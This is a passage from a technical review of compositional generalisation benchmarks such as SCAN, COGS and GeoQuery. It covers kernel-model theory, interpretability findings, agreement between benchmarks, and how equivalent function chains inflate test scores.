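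Researchers who measure inductive bias must also decide how to choose among trained networks, a problem Csordás and colleagues had met on COGS. *Training Neural Networks as Recognizers of Formal Languages* (2024) compared two methods, using networks trained on strings of up to 40 symbols and tested on strings of up to 500. Choosing with validation strings of up to 40 symbols measured inductive bias, and choosing with strings of up to 80 measured what the architecture could express. The second method gave higher scores, as expected, but both ranked the architectures in the same order on almost every task. Even validation on strings no longer than the training strings therefore seems to show which architecture does better.

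### What theory permits

Experiments cover only the networks and tasks that someone has tried, but Lippl and Stachenfeld (2025), in *When Does Compositional Structure Yield Compositional Generalization?*, proved a result for a whole class of learners called kernel models. A kernel model represents its inputs in a fixed way and learns only a weighted sum of the features in that representation. Very wide neural networks behave approximately like kernel models during training, so kernel models are a mathematically convenient substitute for them.

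The theorem covers inputs made of separate components, such as a colour and a shape, and representations in which the similarity of two inputs depends only on how many components they share. Such a model can fit any training set. Its output for a training input with components a and b has the form

f(a, b) = f₁(a) + f₂(b) + f₁₂(a, b),

where the last term is a value for that particular combination. For a combination that was not in the training set, the last term drops out and the model can only compute f₁(a) + f₂(b). With three or more components, it can also add values for any partial combination that it has seen. Lippl and Stachenfeld call this conjunction-wise additivity.

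The theorem permits a task in which each symbol stands for a hidden number and the answer is the sum of two of these numbers. The model learns a value for each symbol and adds the values for new pairs. The theorem also permits learning an order. If A is larger than B and B is larger than C, the model can give each item a rank and compare two items by subtracting one rank from the other.

It forbids learning which items are equivalent. Suppose that A, B and C belong together, and so do D, E and F. The training set contains neighbouring pairs, such as A with B and B with C, and a few mismatches, such as B with E. The model should give a positive number for equivalent items and a negative one otherwise. Four of the new pairs then require the following:

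- f₁(A) + f₂(C) and f₁(D) + f₂(F) must both be positive.
- f₁(A) + f₂(F) and f₁(D) + f₂(C) must both be negative.

Both lines contain the same four values, so they have the same total, which cannot be both positive and negative. Training on the other pairs cannot change this.

Even on permitted tasks, the training data can cause two kinds of failure. The first is the memorisation leak. When a model learns sums, it stores part of each answer in the term for the particular combination, and that part is missing for new pairs. Lippl and Stachenfeld derived the size of the error for training sets that contain every pair involving at least one of p chosen symbols. The model's answer is the true sum multiplied by

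m = pS / (1 + (p − 2)S),

where S, at most 0.5, measures how strongly the representation encodes single symbols as opposed to pairs. With S = 0.4 and p = 1, m is 0.67, so a true sum of 6 comes out as 4. With p = 4, m rises to 0.89. This is another case in which pairing more symbols with the rest improves generalisation.

The second failure is shortcut bias. In one task, a context signal determines whether the first or the second feature decides the category. The hardest training set leaves out every input whose first feature points to category 2 and whose second points to category 1. Among the remaining inputs, context 1 usually goes with category 1 and context 2 with category 2, so the context alone predicts two thirds of the answers. Some models learn this shortcut and memorise the exceptions. They then get every left-out input wrong, because the shortcut fails on all of them.

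Lippl and Stachenfeld found both failures in convolutional networks and Vision Transformers (Transformers that process images) trained on pairs and triples of pictures. On the hardest version of the context task, these networks did worse than chance.

The theorem does not limit all neural networks. In an earlier version of the paper, Lippl and Stachenfeld (2024) showed that networks can learn equivalence if they change their internal representations during training. They have not tested large language models, and the theory does not apply directly to SCAN because it covers only inputs with a fixed number of components and outputs that are a single number. But it helps explain why results differ so much between benchmarks that are all said to test composition, since tasks that look alike can require different kinds of computation.

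Wiedemer, Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Generalization from First Principles*, started from the other end and asked what would guarantee success. Their example is a picture of two coloured shapes, one of which may cover the other. The model receives the position, size, shape and colour of each and has to draw the picture. Their proof requires three main conditions, along with some technical ones:

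1. Every setting of each shape occurs somewhere in training, though not in every combination.
2. The training pictures are varied enough to reveal what each shape contributes. If the front shape always hides the same part of the one behind, no learner can know what is there.
3. The model already has the right way of combining the parts, here drawing one shape over the other.

The experiments show how much the third condition matters. Two networks were trained on pictures in which one of the shapes was always in one of a few standard forms, and both fitted the training data. On the full range of pictures, the network with the combining step built in reached an R² of 0.95, where 1 is perfect. An ordinary network of the same size reached −0.50, worse than always guessing the average. Making the training pictures less varied reduced the first network's score to 0.59.

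SCAN's jump split meets a rough counterpart of the first condition, since "jump" does occur in training. A standard network does not meet the third, and Wiedemer and colleagues note that in language the way of combining parts is unknown and has to be learned. Their conditions are also sufficient but not necessary, and one of their networks violated the second and still reached 0.98. The theorem can therefore be used to explain a success but not to predict a failure. Lippl and Stachenfeld's result does rule out success for one class of models.

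Newer work applies these questions to language models. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) gives conditions under which training can recover the hidden modules behind examples of reasoning, which would let a model handle new combinations of them. *Exemplar Retrieval Without Overhypothesis Induction* (2026) describes a result by Kawata and colleagues that what a Transformer learns depends on how diverse the training data is. It learns either to look up information by its content, which works on new inputs, or to use a shortcut based on position, which does not, and the switch between the two is sharp. This result is the closest theoretical counterpart to the experiments with extra verbs.

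### Evidence from inside the network

A correct answer doesn't show how a network produced it. Patel and colleagues compared word embeddings, but these show only which words a network treats as similar. *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization* (Kumon and Yanaka, 2025) tested whether a network's answers depend on syntax.

They trained a small Transformer from scratch to translate English into Japanese or into logical forms. In training, prepositional phrases were attached only to direct objects ("gave the pen on the table to Liam"). One test put them on indirect objects ("gave the girl in the room a hat") and another on subjects. The analysis had two steps:

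1. They searched for a subnetwork, a subset of the trained weights that generalises well by itself. A second training procedure decides which weights to switch off and leaves the values of the others unchanged.
2. They erased information about syntax, such as where phrases begin and end, from every layer and measured how far accuracy fell.

| Test | Whole network | Best subnetwork |
|---|---|---|
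| Indirect objects, translation | 47.0% | 91.4% |
| Indirect objects, logical forms | 55.3% | 91.2% |
| Subjects, translation | 0.0% | 57.0% |
| Subjects, logical forms | 0.1% | 12.4% |

The whole network's scores appear to greatly underestimate what it has learned, though some of the improvement may come from the search itself, because Kumon and Yanaka chose the weights using examples of the structures under test. They cite earlier work indicating that a network learns little from such a search alone.

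The erasure experiments are another reason not to treat 91% as success. When Kumon and Yanaka erased all information about phrase boundaries, the subnetwork's accuracy fell to almost zero, so it does use syntax. Accuracy fell much less when they erased only the information about phrases attached to indirect objects, even though a compositional solution would need that information for every test sentence. The subnetwork must therefore have got some of these sentences right in another way. It had acquired this non-syntactic solution by about epoch 200 of 500, and the part that relied on syntax kept improving afterwards.

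Erasing the information about phrases modifying direct objects considerably raised accuracy on phrases modifying subjects. The network had apparently tied such phrases too closely to the one position where they appeared in training, much as Jabbar and colleagues' surprisal measurements suggested. Kumon and Yanaka also added training sentences with relative clauses on both direct and indirect objects. Accuracy on indirect objects rose by about 40%, and the gain depended on the relevant syntax. More varied structures therefore improved both the score and the way the network reached it. Moisio and colleagues' accuracy figures could not establish the second improvement.

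Studies of other small networks have found cleaner mechanisms. Tang, Lake and Jazayeri (2025), in *An explainable transformer circuit for compositional generalization*, identified the circuit, or set of internal parts, that a compact Transformer uses to work out a rule from examples and apply it. They confirmed the circuit's role by disabling parts of it, and changed the network's answers predictably by editing its activity. *Representational Homomorphism Predicts and Improves Compositional Generalization In Transformer Language Model* (2026) reports that a structural property of a Transformer's representations predicts how well it generalises, and that rewarding this property during training improves generalisation.

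Finding compositional structure inside a network does not prove that the network will use it. Moisio and colleagues point to research in which networks had compositional representations but did not behave compositionally. In Yao and Koller's BART, for example, the encoder had most of the syntax that the decoder failed to use. Kumon and Yanaka caution that their results may not carry over to larger models. They also avoided pretrained models, because they could not control which structures had appeared in the pretraining data.

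## Comparing benchmarks with each other and with natural language

A SCAN score matters beyond SCAN only if it predicts how a model will do on other tasks. Researchers can check this by training the same models on SCAN and on those tasks and comparing the scores.

Psychologists say a test has construct validity if it measures what its designers intend, which is hard to establish for things they cannot observe directly, such as personality. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) applies the idea to language-model benchmarks and lists several signs of it. Scores should predict later performance (predictive validity), agree with scores on other tests of the same ability (convergent validity), and agree less with scores on tests of other abilities (discriminant validity). SCAN, COGS and the MCD splits all have the same declared purpose, so models that do well on one should tend to do well on the others.

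### Do the benchmarks agree?

Liu, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Do Question Answering Modeling Improvements Hold Across Benchmarks?*, proposed a measure of agreement that they called concurrence:

1. Choose a set of modelling approaches, each consisting of an architecture and a training procedure.
2. Train and test every approach on benchmark A, then train and test every approach afresh on benchmark B.
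3. For each pair of approaches, check whether the two benchmarks put the same one ahead.
4. Subtract the number of disagreements from the number of agreements, and divide by the number of pairs.

The result is a correlation called Kendall's τ (tau). It is 1 if the benchmarks rank the approaches identically, −1 if they rank them in reverse order, and about 0 if the rankings are unrelated.

Liu, Lee and colleagues compared 32 question-answering benchmarks using 20 approaches and counted a τ above 0.8 as high. Six benchmarks with human-written questions mostly agreed well with each other, with values between 0.69 and 0.94. The synthetic benchmark bAbI, which has simple questions about a simulated toy world, agreed poorly with these six, but a synthetic benchmark that the group built without any natural language agreed closely. It did so because it tested skills that also help on real questions,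 such as recognising paraphrases. A synthetic test can therefore predict performance on real text if both need the same skills.

In *The Validity of Evaluation Results*, Sun, Williams and Hupkes applied the measure to compositional generalisation, ranking six models on 18 splits of four datasets. The models were an LSTM, a bidirectional LSTM, a Transformer trained from scratch, the pretrained models T5 and BART, and Neural-BTG, a network designed for compositional tasks. The SCAN and COGS datasets are synthetic, while people wrote the questions in GeoQuery and in Spider, where the model turns a question into a database query.

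| Splits compared | Mean concurrence |
|---|---|
| A split with itself, using different random seeds | 0.76 |
| Two splits of human-written datasets | 0.54 |
| Two splits of the same dataset | 0.38 |
| The same kind of split on different datasets | 0.32 |
| Two splits of synthetic datasets | 0.22 |
| One synthetic and one human-written | 0.19 |
| All 153 pairs of splits | 0.22 |

Sun and colleagues lowered the threshold for high concurrence from 0.8 to 0.7 because even repeated runs on one split agreed only to 0.76. Only 10 of the 153 pairs passed the lower threshold, and seven of those were pairs of GeoQuery and Spider splits.

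Differences in the kind of compositional generalisation tested don't seem to explain why the benchmarks disagree, because splits of the same kind hardly agree across datasets. The length splits of the four datasets have a mean concurrence of 0.16. On SCAN's length split, the LSTM came first with 15.3%, T5 scored 14.1% and the Transformer 0.0%. On GeoQuery's length split, T5 came first with 41.1%, the Transformer scored 22.0% and the LSTM 18.5%. Going by the average scores of all six models, the two splits rank seven pairs of models in the same order and seven in the opposite order, with one tie, which gives a τ of zero. The published figure is −0.09.

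These numbers are rough. Six models make only 15 pairs, so a single reversal changes τ by 0.13. Some of the high values also rest on tiny differences in score. A SCAN split that holds out a command template has a concurrence of 0.76 with the random split of Spider, and the six models rank in the same order by average score on both. But five of the six score between 0.0% and 1.1% on the SCAN split, so the match could easily be luck. Sun and colleagues found no relation between the difficulty of two splits and their concurrence, which suggests that scores near zero do not explain the low average.

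The most striking discrepancy between the benchmarks is in how the two pretrained models, T5 and BART, compare. They score alike on COGS (82.9% and 78.6%) and on GeoQuery's standard split (92.5% and 89.2%), but on SCAN's jump split T5 scores 95.0% and BART 0.4%. The SCAN scores alone would therefore be a very poor guide to how the two models compare on real questions. Furrer and colleagues had suggested that pretraining helps on the jump split by teaching a model which words are alike. BART has presumably also learned that "jump" resembles "run", so this cannot be the whole explanation.

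Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 language models on 56 benchmarks and grouped the benchmarks by the ability or safety property that each is supposed to measure. Safety benchmarks with the same label often agreed only weakly. Capability benchmarks had the opposite problem. Model rankings on reasoning tests, for example, often agreed as strongly with rankings on other kinds of test as with one another. In some cases a shared format, such as multiple choice, mattered more than a shared label, much as Sun and colleagues found that the choice of dataset mattered more than the kind of split. Desai and colleagues note that weak agreement could mean either that one of the tests is invalid or that both are valid but measure different things that share a name.

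### Human-written questions

Shaw, Chang and colleagues (2020), in *Compositional Generalization and Natural Language Variation*, had reached a similar conclusion about SCAN by comparing it directly with GeoQuery. They used GeoQuery's standard split and added a length split and a version of the MCD split. Keysers and colleagues' method requires the rules behind every question, which aren't available for questions that people wrote. Shaw and colleagues therefore calculated compound divergence from the formal queries alone, and called the result a TMCD (target maximum compound divergence) split.

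| Model | SCAN jump | SCAN length | GeoQuery standard | GeoQuery length | GeoQuery TMCD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CGPS | 98.8% | 20.3% | 62.1% | 9.3% | 32.3% |
| Russin and colleagues | 91.0% | 15.2% | 77.5% | 23.6% | 0.0% |
| T5-base | 99.5% | 14.4% | 92.9% | 39.1% | 54.3% |
| NQG | 100% | 100% | 76.8% | 37.4% | 41.1% |
| NQG with T5 | 100% | 100% | 92.9% | 52.2% | 56.6% |

CGPS, a model designed with SCAN in mind, beats T5 on SCAN's length split but gets less than a quarter of T5's score on GeoQuery's length split. Shaw and colleagues concluded that rankings on SCAN are "not very predictive" of rankings on GeoQuery.

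NQG, their own system, illustrates the same point more clearly. It looks for the smallest grammar that reproduces the training data, starting with one rule per training example and repeatedly adding a general rule whenever this lets it delete enough specific ones. On SCAN it learns rules such as "x thrice means x x x" and gets everything right, including the jump split with its three example verbs. A strong preference for short descriptions is therefore enough to solve SCAN. On GeoQuery's standard split, the grammar answers 80% of the questions, and 96% of those answers are correct. On Spider it answers at most 1.5% of questions, because the query language has a complicated syntax that seldom matches the question phrase by phrase. The combined system in the last row uses the grammar's answer where there is one and T5's otherwise, so on Spider it is effectively T5.

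Pretraining confounds the comparison between CGPS and T5, because only T5 is pretrained. CGPS trails T5 by 31 points even on the standard split, where the test questions resemble the training questions, so its low scores may reflect trouble with ordinary English rather than a failure of its compositional bias. A cleaner experiment would add a bias that helps on SCAN to a single architecture and measure its effect on other datasets.

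### Translation

Chaabouni, Dessì and Kharitonov (2021), in *Can Transformers Jump Around Right in Natural Language?*, ran that experiment. They took two features of the convolutional network that had scored 69.2% on the jump split and added them to an ordinary Transformer. One is a gate, a learned number between 0 and 1 in each layer that scales down the output of attention. The other is a preference for nearby words, which they built in three ways: replacing attention within the sentence with convolutions, blocking attention beyond a fixed distance, or letting the network learn how much weight to give each distance, as T5 does.

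They then trained all the versions on translation, which is usually scored with BLEU. BLEU runs from 0 to 100 and measures how much a translation overlaps with a human one.

| Transformer | SCAN jump | German to English (BLEU) | English to Nepali (BLEU) | New noun–adjective pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 3.4% | 34.64 | 4.43 | 64% |
| + gate | 17.2% | 34.28 | 4.36 | 70% |
| + gate and convolutions | 25.7% | 33.44 | 4.63 | 67% |
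| + gate and fixed distance | 33.6% | 34.32 | 4.12 | 68% |
| + gate and learned distances | 43.0% | 34.66 | 5.01 | 73% |

On German to English translation, which has plenty of training data, the version with learned distances did as well as the standard Transformer, and the other versions that had helped on SCAN did worse. The version with learned distances also beat the standard Transformer on translation between English and two languages with little training data, Nepali and Sinhala. The gains were 0.2 to 0.6 BLEU points, or 3.6% to 13.1%, and all the translations were poor. The version with a fixed distance scored ten times as high as the standard Transformer on SCAN's jump split but did worse in all four directions between English and these two languages.

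The last column comes from a test that Chaabouni and colleagues designed to resemble the jump split in real language. In French, some adjectives go before the noun ("nouvelle réponse", new response) and others after it ("réponse spécifique", specific response). The team filtered 1.6 million sentence pairs from the proceedings of the European Parliament so that each of eight nouns appeared with only one adjective. "Response", for example, appeared with "specific" but never with "new". The 659 test sentences pair these nouns with adjectives that go on the other side of the noun, and the score is the share of translations that contain both the right noun and the right adjective. Typical errors were omitting the adjective and replacing it with a synonym that keeps the familiar order, such as "solution adéquate" for "bonne solution" (good solution).

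The version with learned distances raised the score from 64% to 73%, the only significant improvement in the column. Chaabouni and colleagues concluded that the bias SCAN rewards is useful when data is scarce or when the test differs from the training data, as long as designers do not tailor the model to SCAN.

The first row of the table matters just as much to the claim that SCAN underestimates generalisation. The standard Transformer scored 3.4% on the jump split and 64% on the French test, even though the French score counts correct synonyms as errors. The gap in the French training data is milder, because "response" occurs inside full sentences, whereas "jump" occurs only alone. But a learner of real French is much more likely to meet the milder gap, and a near-zero SCAN score would have poorly predicted how this architecture handles it.

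### Why a simple network can do well on SCAN

SCAN can also make a network look better than it is. Bastings and colleagues noticed that the next action in a SCAN answer depends very little on the actions before it. To translate "walk twice and run left", a network can move along the command and write out the actions for each phrase. It has to count for "twice" and "thrice", but it never has to look back at what it has written. In translation between human languages, by contrast, a good next word depends heavily on the words already chosen.

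To test this, they cut a connection in the decoder so that it no longer received the symbol it had just written. They also reversed the dataset to create NACS, in which the network reads the actions and writes a command that produces them. Several commands may be correct, and the scorer accepts any of them. Four left turns, for instance, could come from "turn around left" or "turn opposite left twice". After writing "left", the network must stop if its second word was "around" but add "twice" if it was "opposite", so it has to keep track of its own output.

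| Network with attention | SCAN random | NACS random | SCAN turn left | NACS turn left | English to French (BLEU) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple recurrent | 100% | 99.8% | 81.1% | 44.1% | 29.1 |
| Simple recurrent, cut | 100% | 61.1% | 92.0% | 18.6% | 27.5 |
| GRU | 100% | 99.8% | 59.1% | 55.9% | 32.1 |
| GRU, cut | 100% | 51.2% | 90.8% | 16.9% | 30.2 |
| LSTM | 100% | 99.1% | 83.8% | 48.3% | 31.5 |
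| LSTM, cut | 100% | 38.9% | 57.6% | 17.2% | 28.7 |

The cut networks are perfect on SCAN's random split but score between 39% and 61% on the reversed split. On SCAN's "turn left" split, cutting the connection improves two of the three networks, the GRU by more than 30 points. On both NACS and translation, it makes every network worse, so choosing between the two GRUs by their "turn left" scores would mean choosing the one that translates worse.

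The jump split does not have this flaw to the same degree. All the networks did badly on it. The best, the intact GRU, scored 12.5%, and the cut GRU scored 0.7%. The flaw returns when 32 longer "jump" commands are added to the training data. The cut GRU then got all the remaining SCAN commands right but only 10.9% of the NACS ones, while the intact GRU scored 99.6% on SCAN and 42.0% on NACS.

A pretrained model can also do much better on NACS than on SCAN. In Sun and colleagues' comparison, BART scored 0.4% on SCAN's jump split and 67.6% on the same split of NACS. One possible reason is that NACS answers are English words, whereas SCAN's actions are unfamiliar symbols that BART has to learn to place. This would fit Patel and colleagues' finding that networks struggle mainly with actions they have never placed in a longer output.

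Bastings and colleagues also found that an earlier experiment had underestimated how well neural models generalise. They repeated the translation test with the invented word "daxy", in which Lake and Baroni's network had translated one of eight new sentences correctly. Their GRU with attention, trained with small batches and early stopping, translated 17 of 24 sentences correctly over three runs (70.8%).

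### Combinations that are new in name only

A test of new combinations assumes that a combination missing from the training set is new to the network. Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, showed that this assumption can fail badly. Their tasks are chains of simple functions, or modules, that change a string of letters. Take three of them:

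- Filter keeps only the vowels.
- Mode returns the most frequent letter.
- Sort puts the letters in alphabetical order.

Applying filter, then mode, then sort to "banana" gives "aaa", "a" and "a". Applying mode, then sort, then filter gives "a" at every step. The two chains give the same final result for every string whose most frequent letter is a vowel, but they can differ on other strings. For "pepper", the first chain gives "e" and the second gives nothing, because filter removes the "p" that mode selected.

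Pruthi and colleagues call two chains F and F′ composition equivalent on a set of inputs S if F(x) = F′(x) for every x in S. If a benchmark trains on one chain and tests on the other, the test chain looks new but computes a function the network has already learned. The share of test chains that have an equivalent in the training set measures the benchmark's exposure to this problem.

They built two datasets to measure the effect. In the uniform dataset, each of six modules replaces every letter with another according to its own random table, and no two orders of these modules are equivalent. The diverse dataset uses filter, mode, sort and three other string operations, which produce many full or partial equivalences. They trained small Transformers on 100,000 examples, each with the names of the modules, an input string and the output. Direct models saw only the final output, while step-by-step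 models also saw the result after each module.

On the uniform dataset, the direct models scored exactly 0% on new chains of every length from two to six. For chains of six, they had trained on 576 of the 720 possible orders and could apply those to new strings almost perfectly, yet they got none of the other 144 right. When Pruthi and colleagues added a seventh module that does nothing, the direct models became nearly perfect. Moving this module within a chain creates a chain with a different name and the same effect, so the networks could now pass the test without combining functions, which they were no better at doing.

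The diverse dataset allowed a more gradual test. Pruthi and colleagues ran every chain of six on 1,000 strings, linked any two chains that agreed on at least 1% of them, and treated each linked group as one class. They then controlled how many test chains shared a class with a training chain:

| Equivalences shared between training and test | Accuracy of direct models |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.4% |
| 20% | 6.2% |
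| 50% | 10.0% |
| 70% | 44.9% |
| 100% | 78.2% |

Accuracy stays below 100% even in the last row, partly because some equivalences hold for only some strings and partly because a network needs examples of about four or five members of a class before it handles the rest. On random splits, 12-layer networks followed the same trends as the small ones. Gemma 3, a pretrained model with a billion weights, showed the same dependence on shared equivalences after fine-tuning.

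The 1% threshold is questionable because two chains that agree on one string in a hundred are hardly the same function. Pruthi and colleagues also tried stricter thresholds. When chains had to agree on 95% of strings to count as equivalent, the direct models scored 84%, even though the training and test data shared no equivalent chains by that definition. They attribute the high score to weaker equivalences that this threshold did not count. That is plausible, but a low threshold also merges chains into large families. One class consists mostly of chains that end with the same two modules, so holding it out also removes that ending from the training data. The uniform dataset gives clearer evidence because its random splits avoid this problem.

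The missing ending is an example of the study's other factor, module coverage. A network may meet a module in the test at a position where it seldom or never appeared in training, or next to an unfamiliar neighbour. Pruthi and colleagues measured the mismatch with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when training and test have the same distribution and grows as they come apart:

D = (1/k) Σⱼ Σᵢ qⱼ(i) ln [qⱼ(i) / pⱼ(i)],

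where k is the length of the chain, and pⱼ(i) and qⱼ(i) are the shares of training and test chains with module i in position j. Accuracy fell steadily as D rose, for direct and step-by-step models alike. Equivalences made the fall steeper, which the authors attribute to shortcuts that stop working when the modules move. SCAN's jump split is an extreme case of poor coverage.

### Models that show their steps

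Step-by-step models did far better than direct models. On chains of the same length as those in training, they were nearly perfect on both datasets, including the uniform one, where the direct models scored zero. On longer or shorter chains, they did well only near the training length, and Pruthi and colleagues attribute most of this pattern to module coverage.

On the diverse dataset, step-by-step models often wrote a wrong intermediate result followed by the right final one, so they had reached the answer by another route. On the uniform dataset, where no such route exists, final answers were exactly as accurate as the full working. A benchmark based only on final answers can therefore overstate how well a model carries out each step.

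The last experiment moved to a larger pretrained model, Llama 3 with 8 billion weights, and to real programs. LiveCodeBench is a coding benchmark that includes a task in which the model has to predict a program's output. It contains several people's solutions to the same problem, which are equivalent by definition. The experiment worked as follows:

1. Select nine problems with six solutions each.
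2. Put four of the six solutions into the fine-tuning data for none, five or all nine of the problems, keeping the amount of data constant.
3. Fine-tune the model and test it on solutions that it has not seen.

Accuracy rose substantially when other solutions to the same problems were in the fine-tuning data, and only slightly when they were not. Replacing the function names with random strings did not change this, so the model was not simply linking a name to its usual outputs. Accuracy also rose on a few problems that had no solutions in the fine-tuning data, perhaps because they resembled other problems there.

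Pruthi and colleagues do not claim that equivalence is the only cause of the gains on LiveCodeBench, where they could not control the length, order or structure of the programs. They also assume that Llama's pretraining did not include this kind of task. Their evidence is the model's score before fine-tuning, but that score cannot establish whether the model had read the solutions themselves. Their main findings concern modules applied one after another, and it is an open question whether they extend to nested structures such as the clauses in COGS.

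They conclude that benchmark designers should call a test combination new only if it computes something that no training combination does. SCAN's random split does not meet this standard. "Walk and run" and "run after walk" have the same answer, and every command joined by "and" has an equivalent joined by "after". The training set contains 80% of commands, so about four in five of the joined test commands have their equivalent in it. This probably did not inflate the scores much, because Lake and Baroni's network still reached 93% when it trained on only 4% of commands and had seen few of the equivalents.

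### Errors in both directions

A test item usually requires several abilities, so a single test can understate one ability and overstate another. To answer "jump twice" in the jump split, a network has to interpret "twice" correctly and also infer from a single example that "jump" can be combined with it. A network that can do only the first scores zero, so the score understates its ability to interpret "twice". In Patel and colleagues' experiment, "jump" meant WALK and the Transformer was nearly perfect, which shows that it could interpret "twice".

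A benchmark overstates generalisation when an item has an easier solution than its designer intended. For example, a pretrained model may rely on words it already knows. T5 scored 70.3% on SCAN's "turn left" split, but only 20.0% when Sun and colleagues replaced words with invented ones.

A single study can both underestimate and overestimate the same architecture. On the uniform dataset, the direct models score 0%, which understates what a small Transformer can learn about chains of functions, because the same network is nearly perfect when its training data includes the intermediate results. When the dataset includes a module that does nothing, the direct models' near-perfect score overstates their ability, because they still cannot combine functions.

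In Patel and colleagues' own experiment, keeping "jump" isolated prevents networks from passing by reusing an answer from the training data. Otherwise, composition equivalence would also raise a doubt about the result, since more varied training data could give more test items an equivalent in the training set.
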